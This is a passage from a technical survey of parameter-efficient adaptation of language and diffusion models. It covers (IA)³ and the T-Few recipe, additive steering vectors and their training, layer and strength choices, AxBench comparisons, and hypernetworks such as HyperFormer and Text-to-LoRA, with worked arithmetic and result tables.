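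The 11-billion-parameter T0 has 24 layers in each half, keys and values of 4,096 entries and an inner feed-forward width of 10,240:

- encoder: 24 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 10,240) = 442,368
- decoder: 24 × (8,192 + 8,192 + 10,240) = 638,976

The learned vectors contain 1,081,344 values in total, or about 0.01 percent of the model's parameter count. At four bytes each, these values take up 4.3 MB, close to the 4.2 MB that Liu and colleagues report. Vectors for 10,000 tasks would need about as much space as T0 itself (41.5 GB).

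### The T-Few recipe

T-Few combines (IA)³ with a base model, a training loss and fixed settings. Liu and colleagues wanted a recipe that works on a new task without adjustment, because a few dozen examples are too few for choosing settings. They picked T0 as the base model because it performed best in their early trials.

The loss has three terms. The first, L_LM, is the usual supervised loss, averaged over the T tokens of the correct answer y to a prompt x. It ignores the wrong answers. But at test time the model ranks all the allowed answers by probability, so a wrong answer can still come out on top. The second term, the unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of the tokens in the N wrong answers ŷ⁽¹⁾ to ŷ⁽ᴺ⁾, where T⁽ⁿ⁾ is the length of the nth:

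L_UL = −[Σₙ Σₜ log(1 − p(ŷₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | x, ŷ₍<t₎⁽ⁿ⁾))] / Σₙ T⁽ⁿ⁾

The third term deals with length. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, which favours short answers. Liu and colleagues therefore rank answers by β, the average log-probability per token, and train the model to give the correct answer the highest β:

β(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

L_LN = −log [exp β(x, y) / (exp β(x, y) + Σₙ exp β(x, ŷ⁽ⁿ⁾))]

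For example, suppose the correct answer has four tokens with probability 0.5 each, and the only wrong answer has one token with probability 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher total probability (0.2 against 0.0625), but the correct answer has the higher average log-probability per token (−0.69 against −1.61). L_LM is 0.69, L_UL is −log 0.8 = 0.22, and L_LN is −log(0.5/0.7) = 0.34. The recipe adds the three losses, so there are no weights to tune.

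Liu and colleagues first pretrained the vectors for 100,000 steps of 16 examples on the mixture of tasks used to train T0. This took about a day on four A100 graphics processors and has to be done only once. Training on each new task then takes 1,000 steps of 8 examples. The optimiser is Adafactor, with a learning rate that rises to 0.003 over the first 60 steps and then falls linearly. Each example uses one of several prompt wordings, chosen at random.

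### Results in 2022

Liu and colleagues first compared methods on T0-3B, the smaller version of T0, using nine datasets that T0 had not seen in training. With all three losses but no pretraining of the vectors, (IA)³ averaged 64.6 percent and full fine-tuning 63.3 percent. No other method beat full fine-tuning. LoRA averaged 62.8 percent and trained 17 times as many values as (IA)³. (IA)³'s lead over full fine-tuning is small, and the ranking depends partly on the loss. With only the ordinary loss, LoRA also slightly beat full fine-tuning, at 61.0 against 60.7 percent.

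They then applied the whole recipe to the 11-billion-parameter T0 and compared the result with GPT-3, which received the training examples in its prompt. They also removed parts of the recipe to see what each contributed.

| Model and method | Average accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| T-Few | 72.4 |
| T-Few without pretrained vectors | 70.8 |
| T-Few without the two extra losses | 68.3 |
| T-Few without either | 69.7 |
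| GPT-3 175B with examples in the prompt | 66.6 |
| GPT-3 13B with examples in the prompt | 60.3 |

Even ordinary training of the vectors did better than GPT-3. The extra losses and the pretraining together added 2.7 points. Pretraining helped only when combined with the extra losses; without them, it lowered the average from 69.7 to 68.3.

T-Few raised T0's average accuracy by about 10 points, from 62.5 to 72.4 percent, if the scores on the individual datasets are averaged the same way for both. GPT-3's average on that basis is 66.6 percent. Liu and colleagues list T0 without further training at 66.9 percent, which would reduce the improvement to 5.5 points and put T0 slightly above GPT-3 already. About 3 of the 10 points come from a single dataset, HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. T0's accuracy there rose from 33.7 to 67.1 percent, still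 below GPT-3's 79.3.

These datasets had also guided the design of the recipe, so the scores may overstate its performance. RAFT is a cleaner test, with 11 practical classification tasks that each have 50 training examples and hidden test answers. T-Few averaged 75.8 percent, compared with 73.5 for the human baseline, 69.6 for the next-best method and 62.7 for GPT-3. It was the first system to beat the human baseline, and did so on seven of the tasks. On one of the other four, detecting hate speech in tweets, it scored 58.6 percent against 72.2 for humans. Liu and colleagues changed their fixed recipe only for a task with 77 possible labels, where they dropped the unlikelihood loss to save memory and listed the labels in the prompt.

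All the tasks were classification or multiple choice. The two extra losses need a list of wrong answers, which tasks like writing a summary or a program don't include, so these losses can't be applied directly to free text. Liu and colleagues left text generation for future work.

### What the recipe cost to run

Liu and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations for a typical question. The question and all its possible answers come to 103 tokens, and each of 41 examples in the prompt adds 98 more. T0 needs about one operation per parameter for each token, because only half of the model processes any given token, while GPT-3 needs two:

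- T-Few: 11 billion × 103 = 1.1 × 10¹² operations
- GPT-3: 2 × 175 billion × (41 × 98 + 103) = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

GPT-3 therefore needs more than 1,000 times as much computation. The method accounts for a factor of 40, because the examples make the input 40 times longer. The remaining factor of 32 comes from comparing a small encoder-decoder with a much larger model. An operator who asks many questions about one task can process the examples once and store their keys and values, which removes nearly all of the factor of 40. Storing them for GPT-3 would take about 38 GB, by the memory formula that Liu and colleagues use.

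Training T-Few on a task takes 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, about as many as GPT-3 uses to answer 20 questions with examples in the prompt. The training took half an hour on one A100 and cost about $2 at 2022 cloud prices. These figures exclude the pretraining of the vectors and of T0.

### Later tests on models that generate text

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists (IA)³ as deprecated and notes its limited capacity, while Hugging Face still recommends it to anyone who needs the smallest possible adapter. Most later experiments use decoder models, which read and write with a single stack of layers, and in these experiments (IA)³ usually does worse than LoRA. Several also use settings very different from T-Few's.

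Wen and Chaudhuri trained StarCoder models of 3 and 15 billion parameters to write code in six less common programming languages. (IA)³ improved both models in every language, but LoRA always improved them more. (IA)³ typically achieved about a third of LoRA's gain. In Rust, for instance, the larger model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 22.4 to 23.5 percent with (IA)³ and to 26.9 percent with LoRA.

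Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, used supervised training to adapt the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 27 datasets. On many classification tasks (IA)³ came close to LoRA, and its results varied least between repeated runs. On tasks that need longer answers, it often left the model worse than before:

| Task | Untrained model | (IA)³ | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-pair classification (MNLI) | 59.2 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
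| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.2 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Short Python snippets (Conala) | 31.2 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Programming problems (APPS) | 21.6 | 18.6 | 20.7 |

All seven methods in the comparison scored below the untrained model on GSM8K, so the drop is not specific to rescaling. Belanec and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches the model the form of the answers but makes them less accurate.

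Two details make this a weak test of (IA)³. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is 60 times lower than T-Few's. The feed-forward vectors also seem to have been in the wrong place. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 entries and an inner feed-forward width of 14,336, so (IA)³ should train 524,288 values. Belanec and colleagues report 196,608, which is the total if the third vector in each layer has 4,096 entries and rescales the feed-forward block's output instead of its inner activations. Hugging Face's library puts the vector there if the user doesn't mark the last feed-forward matrix as feed-forward in the settings.

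(IA)³ did worst in a test with reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on mathematics problems. Before this training, the model averaged 40.5 percent on six benchmarks. Full fine-tuning raised the average to 44.9 percent and LoRA raised it to 42.5, but (IA)³ lowered it to 22.3. On the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for school students, (IA)³ lowered accuracy from 32.4 to 0.7 percent.

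Yin and colleagues conclude that a few vectors are too limited to teach a model to reason better. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not a fall of 18 points, because vectors of ones would have left the model unchanged at 40.5 percent. LoRA at rank 1 scored exactly that. The training of the vectors probably went wrong. All methods used the same learning rate, which was 300 times lower than T-Few's, and Yin and colleagues varied it only for LoRA. Morris and colleagues also trained 13 values successfully, which is evidence against a general lower limit on the number of parameters, at least for easier problems.

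Both comparisons also include training only the gains in layer normalisation, another form of rescaling, which performed better than (IA)³ with about as few trained values. It reached 41.8 percent in Yin's experiment. In Belanec's, it averaged 77.8 over all the datasets, between (IA)³ at 74.7 and LoRA at 80.1. The poor results of (IA)³ in decoder models may therefore depend on where the vectors go and how they are trained, as well as on the small number of values.

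Rescaling activations with a trained vector may still be less useful than adding one to them. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, compared the two operations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 200 training examples per task, and found that adding helped more. They suggest that rescaling is more likely to distort what the model has already learned. They did not test (IA)³, and their method uses both operations on the outputs of selected attention heads. With Llama, this method averaged 70.6 percent on commonsense questions, compared with 66.6 for LoRA and 53.7 for Llama without fine-tuning.

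## Adding learned vectors to activations

An additive vector, often called a steering vector, shifts a model's activations by a fixed amount:

h′ = h + m v

Here h is a token's activation, usually its residual stream at the end of a layer. The vector v has the same length as h and is the same for every input, and the number m sets its strength. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so vectors for all 32 layers total 131,072 values, less than 0.002 percent of the model. Unlike rescaling, addition can change an entry that was zero.

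Papers use the name inconsistently. *Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2025) uses it for a soft prompt of 20 trained vectors placed in front of the input.

### Vectors from contrasting examples

The cheapest way to obtain v requires no training. A researcher records activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't, averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

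Persona vectors, which represent character traits, are computed by this kind of subtraction. The first version of the method, from 2023, used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later versions average over many examples, which Ostermann and colleagues describe as more robust.

Suppose activations have only three entries. Two friendly replies give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two neutral ones give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The means are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and subtracting the neutral mean from the friendly one gives v = (2, −1, 0). The third entry varies between replies, but its mean is the same in both groups, so it is zero in v. At m = 0.5, a new activation of (1, 2, 3) becomes (2, 1.5, 3). At m = 5, it becomes (11, −3, 3), and its first two entries are far outside the range of the examples.

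*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used 100 pairs of prompts to make a model talk like a pirate. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one also asked for pirate speech. The experimenters recorded the activations at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before it answers, and averaged the differences within the pairs to get the vector. They scaled it to length 1, so that the strength m is the distance the activations move. They then chose the layer and strength that changed the model's behaviour most, which were layer 16 with m = 100 for the pirate and m = 150 for Shakespeare. These values of m are of little use for other layers or models, because the typical size of activations varies.

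### Vectors from training

The alternative is to find v by gradient descent while the model stays frozen. In the supervised version, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, include in their benchmark of steering methods, training minimises

L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; h ← h + v)

The vector v is trained with the ordinary supervised loss, computed with v added to the activations. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients at every token position that receives it, so training optimizes one shift for all tokens and examples together. Reinforcement learning works the same way, with a reward instead of reference answers. If v starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as it did without v.

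A contrastive vector reflects any consistent difference between the two sets of texts, even if that difference doesn't affect what the model writes. Training a vector measures its effect on the output directly, but needs many passes through the model.

### Layer, position and strength

Vectors are usually added at middle layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this choice by training a single vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Without a trained vector, the model averaged 14.3 percent on six benchmarks. A vector at layer 14, 15 or 16 raised this to about 40 percent, and one at the last layer raised it to 29.4 percent. Results can differ sharply between neighbouring layers. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 21 percent, which Sinii and colleagues attribute to the normalisation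 step in layer 25.

Most methods add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, though the pirate recipe adds it only to the prompt. The vector's strength has to be found by search. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the one that worked best on half of their test instructions and measured it on the other half. With every method, the answers followed the instructions less well as the vector got stronger. When the vector was added in earlier layers, making it too strong also made the concept appear less in the answers.

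When m is too large, the model repeats itself, produces stray symbols or broken sentences, or answers a different question. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". The paper separates the wanted effect from the damage using pairs of matching answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities measures preference for the concept. Their combined probability measures whether the model can still produce a sensible answer of either kind. As m moves away from zero, preference first changes in proportion to m and then levels off. The combined probability is highest near m = 0 and falls on both sides.

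Xu and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs because training leaves activations in a limited region, and later layers can't properly process an activation pushed far outside it. A formula based on this idea fits most of their curves with R² above 0.95. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, so a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives a more specific mechanism for vectors added to the queries in attention. Adding a vector v with strength m to the query q changes the score for token j by m(v · kⱼ)/√d, where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the key's dimension. The change differs from token to token, so attention shifts between them. A prefix cannot cause this shift within a layer. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention, and stronger steering more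 often drew attention away from them. Blocking nearly all shifts of attention between tokens removed most of the steering effect. Blocking only the shifts away from these important tokens preserved over 95 percent of the effect and reduced the damage to other abilities by a factor of five to seven.

### The same thing as a change of bias

Many linear layers in a neural network compute Wx + b, where b is a bias, a learned vector that does not depend on the input. Adding a steering vector to the output gives

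Wx + b + m v = Wx + (b + m v)

so the steered layer is an ordinary layer with a different bias. A vector added to the residual stream at the end of a transformer layer is equivalent to a new bias on the last feed-forward matrix. An operator can therefore store it in the model permanently, if the architecture allows a bias there. The equivalence fails if the vector applies only at some token positions, because a bias applies at all of them.

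Xu and colleagues use this to write several methods in one form, as a change Δh to a layer's output for an input x:

- additive vector: Δh = m v
- LoRA: Δh = m BAx
- direct training of the layer: Δh = m(ΔW x + Δb)

All but the first depend on x. At rank 1, LoRA's B is a single column and A is a single row, so Ax is one number. LoRA then adds a vector in a fixed direction, as steering does, but the vector's strength varies from token to token.

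They tested all three forms on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, using questions about psychopathic traits and power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. Preference and answer quality changed with m in much the same way for each form. Scaling up a LoRA update too far therefore does damage similar to that caused by steering too strongly.

### From weight updates to vectors

Two other studies from 2026 ask when a shift in activations can stand in for a change of weights. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, start from the feed-forward block of most current models,

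F(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a nonlinear function. For small changes, shifting the input by Δh affects the output through W_gΔh and W_uΔh. Changing the two inner matrices has its effect through ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h, which enter the formula in the same places. But training can also change W_d, and this adds a term that a shift before the block doesn't supply. They conclude that the shift should come after the block. They put it after the addition to the residual stream as well, because the feed-forward output accounts for only 40 to 70 percent of the size of a layer's full output.

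The shift in this argument may depend on the input, and the paper mainly tests a bottleneck adapter at the end of every layer. The adapter came within 1 point of full fine-tuning on average, but this result does not apply to a constant vector. The paper also tests one plain vector per layer, with supervised training on six benchmarks and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. These vectors averaged roughly 1.5 to 5 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA, with over a hundred times as many trained values, ranged from 2.2 points below to 0.8 above. The vectors' largest shortfall was 11.8 points, with Qwen3 4B on ListOps, which involves working through long nested lists of operations.

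Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go in the other direction and compute a steering vector from a finished LoRA adapter. Let s be the strength of the adapter, with 0 for off and 1 for fully on. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

with the derivative taken at s = 0. The derivative plays the part of v, except that it differs between inputs, so they average it over a set of prompts. This gives two sources of error. One is the curvature that the straight-line approximation ignores, and its bound grows with s², so doubling the strength can quadruple the error. The other is the variation between prompts, which averaging discards.

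Combining several behaviours then means adding their vectors. Kunda and colleagues also developed a method for merging adapters that keeps the curvature small. In their tests, the resulting vectors controlled single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out reasoning skills that a model already has, adding a constant vector to its activations might be enough to bring them out. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* by training one vector for the end of each layer. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a solution earned a reward if the correct answer appeared in a marked box. They also trained models with full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA in the same way. The table shows the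 percentage of correct answers for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Model and dataset | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
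| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors match or beat full fine-tuning in two rows and come within 2 points of it in a third. In the other five, they score 5 to 7 points lower, and LoRA closes at least 40 percent of the gap in each row, often much more.

The lowest starting scores probably reflect a failure to box answers more than weak arithmetic, since the Instruct version of the same Llama model starts at 66 percent. Full fine-tuning may also have been poorly tuned for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, where it scored 6.9 points below the vectors and 9.2 below LoRA. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge trying only a narrow range of training settings. Even so, the vectors account for most of the improvement in every row, which agrees with the 13-parameter result of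 Morris and colleagues.

The follow-up study on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a similar result. Vectors in all layers reached 42.9 percent on the six benchmarks, compared with 43.8 for full fine-tuning. These scores come from answers sampled with some randomness. Always picking the most probable token raises the untrained model's score from 14.3 to 24.8 percent, which is more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same change gives two thirds of the gain. The vectors may therefore work partly by making the model's choice of tokens less random.

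### How last-layer and penultimate-layer vectors act

A last-layer vector has no later layers to pass through, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular output tokens. Sinii and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B the vector mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Starting the untrained model's answer with "To", without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. When that model always picked the most probable token, starting with "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later word.

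The penultimate layer's vector passes through one more layer, which made it possible to test each part of that layer separately. In Qwen, adding the vector after the attention step kept over half of its gain, so attention was not essential to most of the effect. The rest came through the values of a single attention head. Attention weights sum to one, so a constant c added to every value passes straight through, whatever the pattern of attention:

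Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + c

Here aⱼ is the attention to token j and vⱼ is its value. A vector trained directly at the point after attention did equally well. The penultimate vector therefore works mainly through the feed-forward block, along with a direct effect on the output. It also made "To" a more likely opening, and made words for steps of work, such as "calculations", more likely than "solution". In Llama, about 70 percent of the gain remained without attention, but no single head accounted for the rest.

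These tests are causal because the experimenters changed one part at a time and measured accuracy. The 2025 study had relied on comparing each vector with the directions for output words. Near the end of Llama, for example, the closest words included "because" and "therefore". That comparison leaves out what later layers do to the vector.

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the Instruct version 94 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. Moving vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the Instruct model worse.

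### The geometry of trained vectors

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained vectors to make a student model imitate a teacher already trained with reinforcement learning. They used five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. One vector per layer recovered over 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. The vectors did much worse with teachers trained in other ways, and sometimes failed completely. When the teacher differed more from the student, full training did best, then LoRA, then vectors, as one would expect if larger differences need corrections that depend on the input.

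Depth had a similar effect. Constant vectors worked in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, where few layers remain to turn a constant vector into a text-specific change. Letting the vector's strength vary with each token's activation improved the results at all four late layers tested. The improvement came from this dependence on the activation, since adding the same number of parameters without it did not help.

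More than one direction can work. Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors, then a second set at right angles to the first, and so on. On science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5 percent with only the first set and 62.0 percent with only the eighth. But in Sinii's smaller test of this kind, at two layers of Qwen, the alternatives did not perform as well as the original vectors.

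The trained vectors also avoid the directions in which activations normally vary most. Only 1 to 2 percent of their squared length lay in the most variable tenth of directions, compared with the 10 percent expected for a random vector. Restricting them to the most variable 30 percent of directions removed most of the benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering does damage whenever it pushes activations outside the region they usually occupy, though a trained vector may be short enough to keep them close to it.

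### Image and video models

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, November 2026) found that constant vectors supply nearly all the correction needed to improve pictures, even though each prompt asks for different objects or words. Diffusion transformers start from random noise and turn it into an image or video over many steps. At each step, the model predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the noisy picture.

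Meral and colleagues studied eight published models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to write legible text or to please human judges. They froze each original model and trained vectors at the end of its layers to reproduce the improved model's velocity, without using any reward. For the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contained 288,768 values, while the LoRA adapter they imitated had 18.8 million. Within the image or text part of the input, the same vectors applied to every token and every prompt, but they could differ between early and late steps.

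The trained vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain in reward for the six image models, and 89.8 and 111.9 percent for the two video models. The contrastive method, which simply averages the difference in activations between the original and improved models, did worse every time, recovering 12 to 79 percent for the image models. For writing text, the part of the trained vectors at right angles to this average kept 96 percent of their gain, so the average pointed almost entirely in the wrong direction.

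Training only the vectors with reinforcement learning, starting from zero, achieved 104 and 105 percent of the original gains on the two rewards tested. Twenty-five human raters found the resulting images about as good as those from the fully improved models.

Adding the same vector can affect prompts differently because the frozen model combines it with the prompt. In Stable Diffusion, attention passes information from text tokens to image tokens. When Meral and colleagues restored the original text keys and values in the image tokens' attention, only 20.5 percent of the gain in legible text and 10.5 percent of the gain in human preference remained.

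The vectors did not fully reproduce the effect of supervised training when it had taught the model something new. They recovered 68 to 83 percent of the improvement in likeness for six fictional people that the original model could not draw, and 73 to 95 percent for four other subjects. LoRA adapters with the same number of parameters did better on these subjects, but had no clear advantage in imitating the models improved by reinforcement learning. All eight of those models were trained with policy-gradient methods, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of preference training.

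### AxBench and the case against steering

Steering did badly on AxBench. The benchmark has 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model must work a concept into its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. A language model gives each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

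Wu and colleagues compared prompts, fine-tuning and several kinds of vector in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model wrote the prompts, one instruction for each concept. For steering, prompts had an average score of 0.894 and LoRA 0.615. The best vector method, which trains a vector to detect the concept as well as to produce it, averaged 0.543. Contrastive vectors averaged 0.239, and vectors trained with the supervised loss averaged 0.026. Contrastive vectors were among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for producing it.

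Sparse autoencoders also did poorly, at 0.165. These networks split activations into many features, each with a direction that can serve as v. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this result in *Steering LLMs?*, where they brought autoencoders close to LoRA's score on the benchmark by using a better procedure to choose and label the features.

Later results for trained vectors are very different too. The table compares scores from Wu and colleagues with those from Xu and colleagues, who used ten of the AxBench concepts. Both columns show results for layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with LoRA and the vector trained on the ordinary supervised loss.

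| Method | Wu and colleagues, 500 concepts | Xu and colleagues, 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 1.519 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.322 | 1.055 |
| Trained vector | 0.024 | 1.449 |

All the scores in the second column are higher, so the ten concepts or the set-up must have been easier. But the trained vector also moved from far behind LoRA to nearly level with it, with the same operation, h + m v. Its failure in 2025 therefore probably came from how it was trained and scaled. With a loss that also penalises the opposite answer, the trained vector scored 1.648 and LoRA 1.641. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector scored higher than LoRA with all three losses tested.

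Xu and colleagues did not test prompts, so these results don't show that vectors beat them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) included prompts in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained vectors and other small modules on preferences between answers, in Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The trained modules remained behind prompting, but the gap narrowed substantially.

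The choice of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. Prompting is a very strong baseline on AxBench because "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is easy to put into words and Gemma had been trained to follow instructions. A constant vector pushes towards the bridge at every token, even where the concept doesn't fit. In the mathematics experiments, the vector pushes towards a general way of working that suits nearly every problem, and a reward measures whether it helps. Those experiments compare the vector with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and no one searched for the best prompt. Starting an answer with "To" had a large effect, which suggests that a good prompt could have achieved some of the same gain.

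Prompts are worse than trained interventions at keeping a concept out of a model's answers when a user tries to elicit it. In the experiments on preference training, attacks in the user's prompt defeated instructions to avoid a concept, but the trained interventions remained effective.

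## Generating adapters with a hypernetwork

Each soft prompt, control vector or ordinary adapter needs its own training run. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, can replace that run with a single forward pass. Here, the weights form a small adapter for a frozen model. Once trained on many tasks, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new task. Early versions took a trained vector for each task as input. Later ones take a written description, a whole document or comments on a failed attempt.

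### One trained vector per task

*Parameter-efficient Multi-task Fine-tuning for Transformers via Shared Hypernetworks* (Karimi Mahabadi, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) introduced HyperFormer to share information across tasks. Separately trained bottleneck adapters share no parameters, so training on a task with plenty of data doesn't help a similar task with little. Fully fine-tuning one model on all the tasks allows this sharing, but improving the model on one task can make it worse at another.

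HyperFormer trains a vector z for each task. A small two-layer network f turns z into the task embedding I, which has 64 entries. In every transformer layer, linear hypernetworks then compute the parts of an adapter from I:

I = f(z)

D = W_D I, U = W_U I

γ = W_γ I, β = W_β I

D and U, once reshaped into matrices, are the two projections of a bottleneck adapter:

h′ = h + LN(U · GELU(D h))

where GELU is a nonlinear function and LN is a layer normalisation with gains γ and offsets β. Because the hypernetwork is linear, U is a weighted sum of 64 matrices that all the tasks share, and the entries of I are the weights. Tasks with similar embeddings therefore get similar adapters.

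Storing 64 such matrices for every adapter in every layer is expensive. With eight tasks, HyperFormer trains 6.86 percent of the model's size per task, compared with 0.87 percent for separate adapters. HyperFormer++ reduces this by using one generator for the whole encoder and one for the whole decoder. So that the adapters can still differ between layers, it trains a vector l for each layer and a vector p for each of the two adapter positions within a layer, and feeds them in with the task:

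I = f(z, l, p)

For T5-base, with a width of 768 and an inner adapter width of 24, one adapter and its layer normalisation have 38,400 values. The model has 24 layers with two adapters each, which makes 48 positions:

- separate adapters: 8 tasks × 48 positions × 38,400 = 14.7 million
- HyperFormer++: 2 generators × 64 × 38,400 = 4.9 million

The vectors for tasks, layers and positions, and the networks that combine them, add 68,000 parameters to the hypernetwork's total. A ninth task would add 1.8 million parameters with separate adapters and 64 with the hypernetwork. With only one or two tasks, separate adapters would need fewer parameters.

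### What the tasks gained from sharing

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested these methods on eight GLUE tasks. The model, T5-base, has 222 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

| Method | Values trained per task, as a share of the model | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one model per task | 100% | 84.67 |
| Separate adapters | 0.87% | 84.88 |
| Full fine-tuning on all tasks together | 12.5% | 85.47 |
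| Adapters trained together, with shared layer normalisation | 0.82% | 85.83 |
| HyperFormer | 6.86% | 86.58 |
| HyperFormer++ | 0.29% | 86.48 |

HyperFormer++ beats separate adapters by 1.6 points. Ordinary adapters achieve more than half of that gain when they are trained together and share layer normalisation, so about 0.65 points are attributable to the generator. Making the jointly trained adapters much larger, at 12.73 percent per task, did not close this gap.

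HyperFormer++ improved most over separate adapters on the small datasets. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored 63.7 and separate adapters scored 59.5. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 75.4 and 68.8, though the RTE test has only about 140 questions. HyperFormer++ was slightly worse on two of the largest datasets.

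Training also updated T5's own layer-normalisation values, so the base model was not completely frozen. Keeping these values fixed lowered the average score of a smaller HyperFormer from 82.47 to 81.29. Removing the generated layer normalisations had a larger effect, lowering it to 79.83.

The next test measured transfer to new datasets with 4 to 2,000 training examples. Each run started from the embedding of the most similar GLUE task. With 16 examples from PAWS, a paraphrase test, HyperFormer++ scored 72.7 percent, jointly trained adapters 63.4 and full fine-tuning 54.2. With four Yelp reviews, the scores were 90.3, 81.4 and 76.9. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, HyperFormer++ did worst of the three with 4 and with 16 examples, but all three scored between 48 and 57 percent.

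These runs trained both the generator and the new embedding. Training only the embedding, which would require just 64 values for a new task, worked less well with few examples and about as well with more. Changing the generator also changes the adapters it produces for earlier tasks, so anyone who wants to keep those adapters has to store the old generator too.

The trained embeddings clustered sensibly, with three sentiment datasets in one group and paraphrase datasets in another. The embedding for CB, an inference dataset, started as a copy of MNLI's and ended up nearest to RTE's, whose texts are more like CB's than MNLI's are. But learning such an embedding requires training examples for the task.

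### A written description of the task

A hypernetwork can generate an adapter from a text description of a task, even if the task has no examples. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021), an early example, first fine-tuned the main network on all the training tasks, with the task description included in the input. It then trained a hypernetwork to generate bottleneck adapters from the same descriptions.

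*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates LoRA matrices for a frozen language model from a text description of the task. A ready-made embedding model turns the description into a vector. The generator, a plain feed-forward network, takes this vector together with trained vectors for the layer and the type of weight matrix, as in HyperFormer++, and outputs the LoRA matrices A and B. It processes all the layers in one batch, so a single forward pass produces the complete adapter. Most of the paper's tests use Mistral-7B-Instruct.

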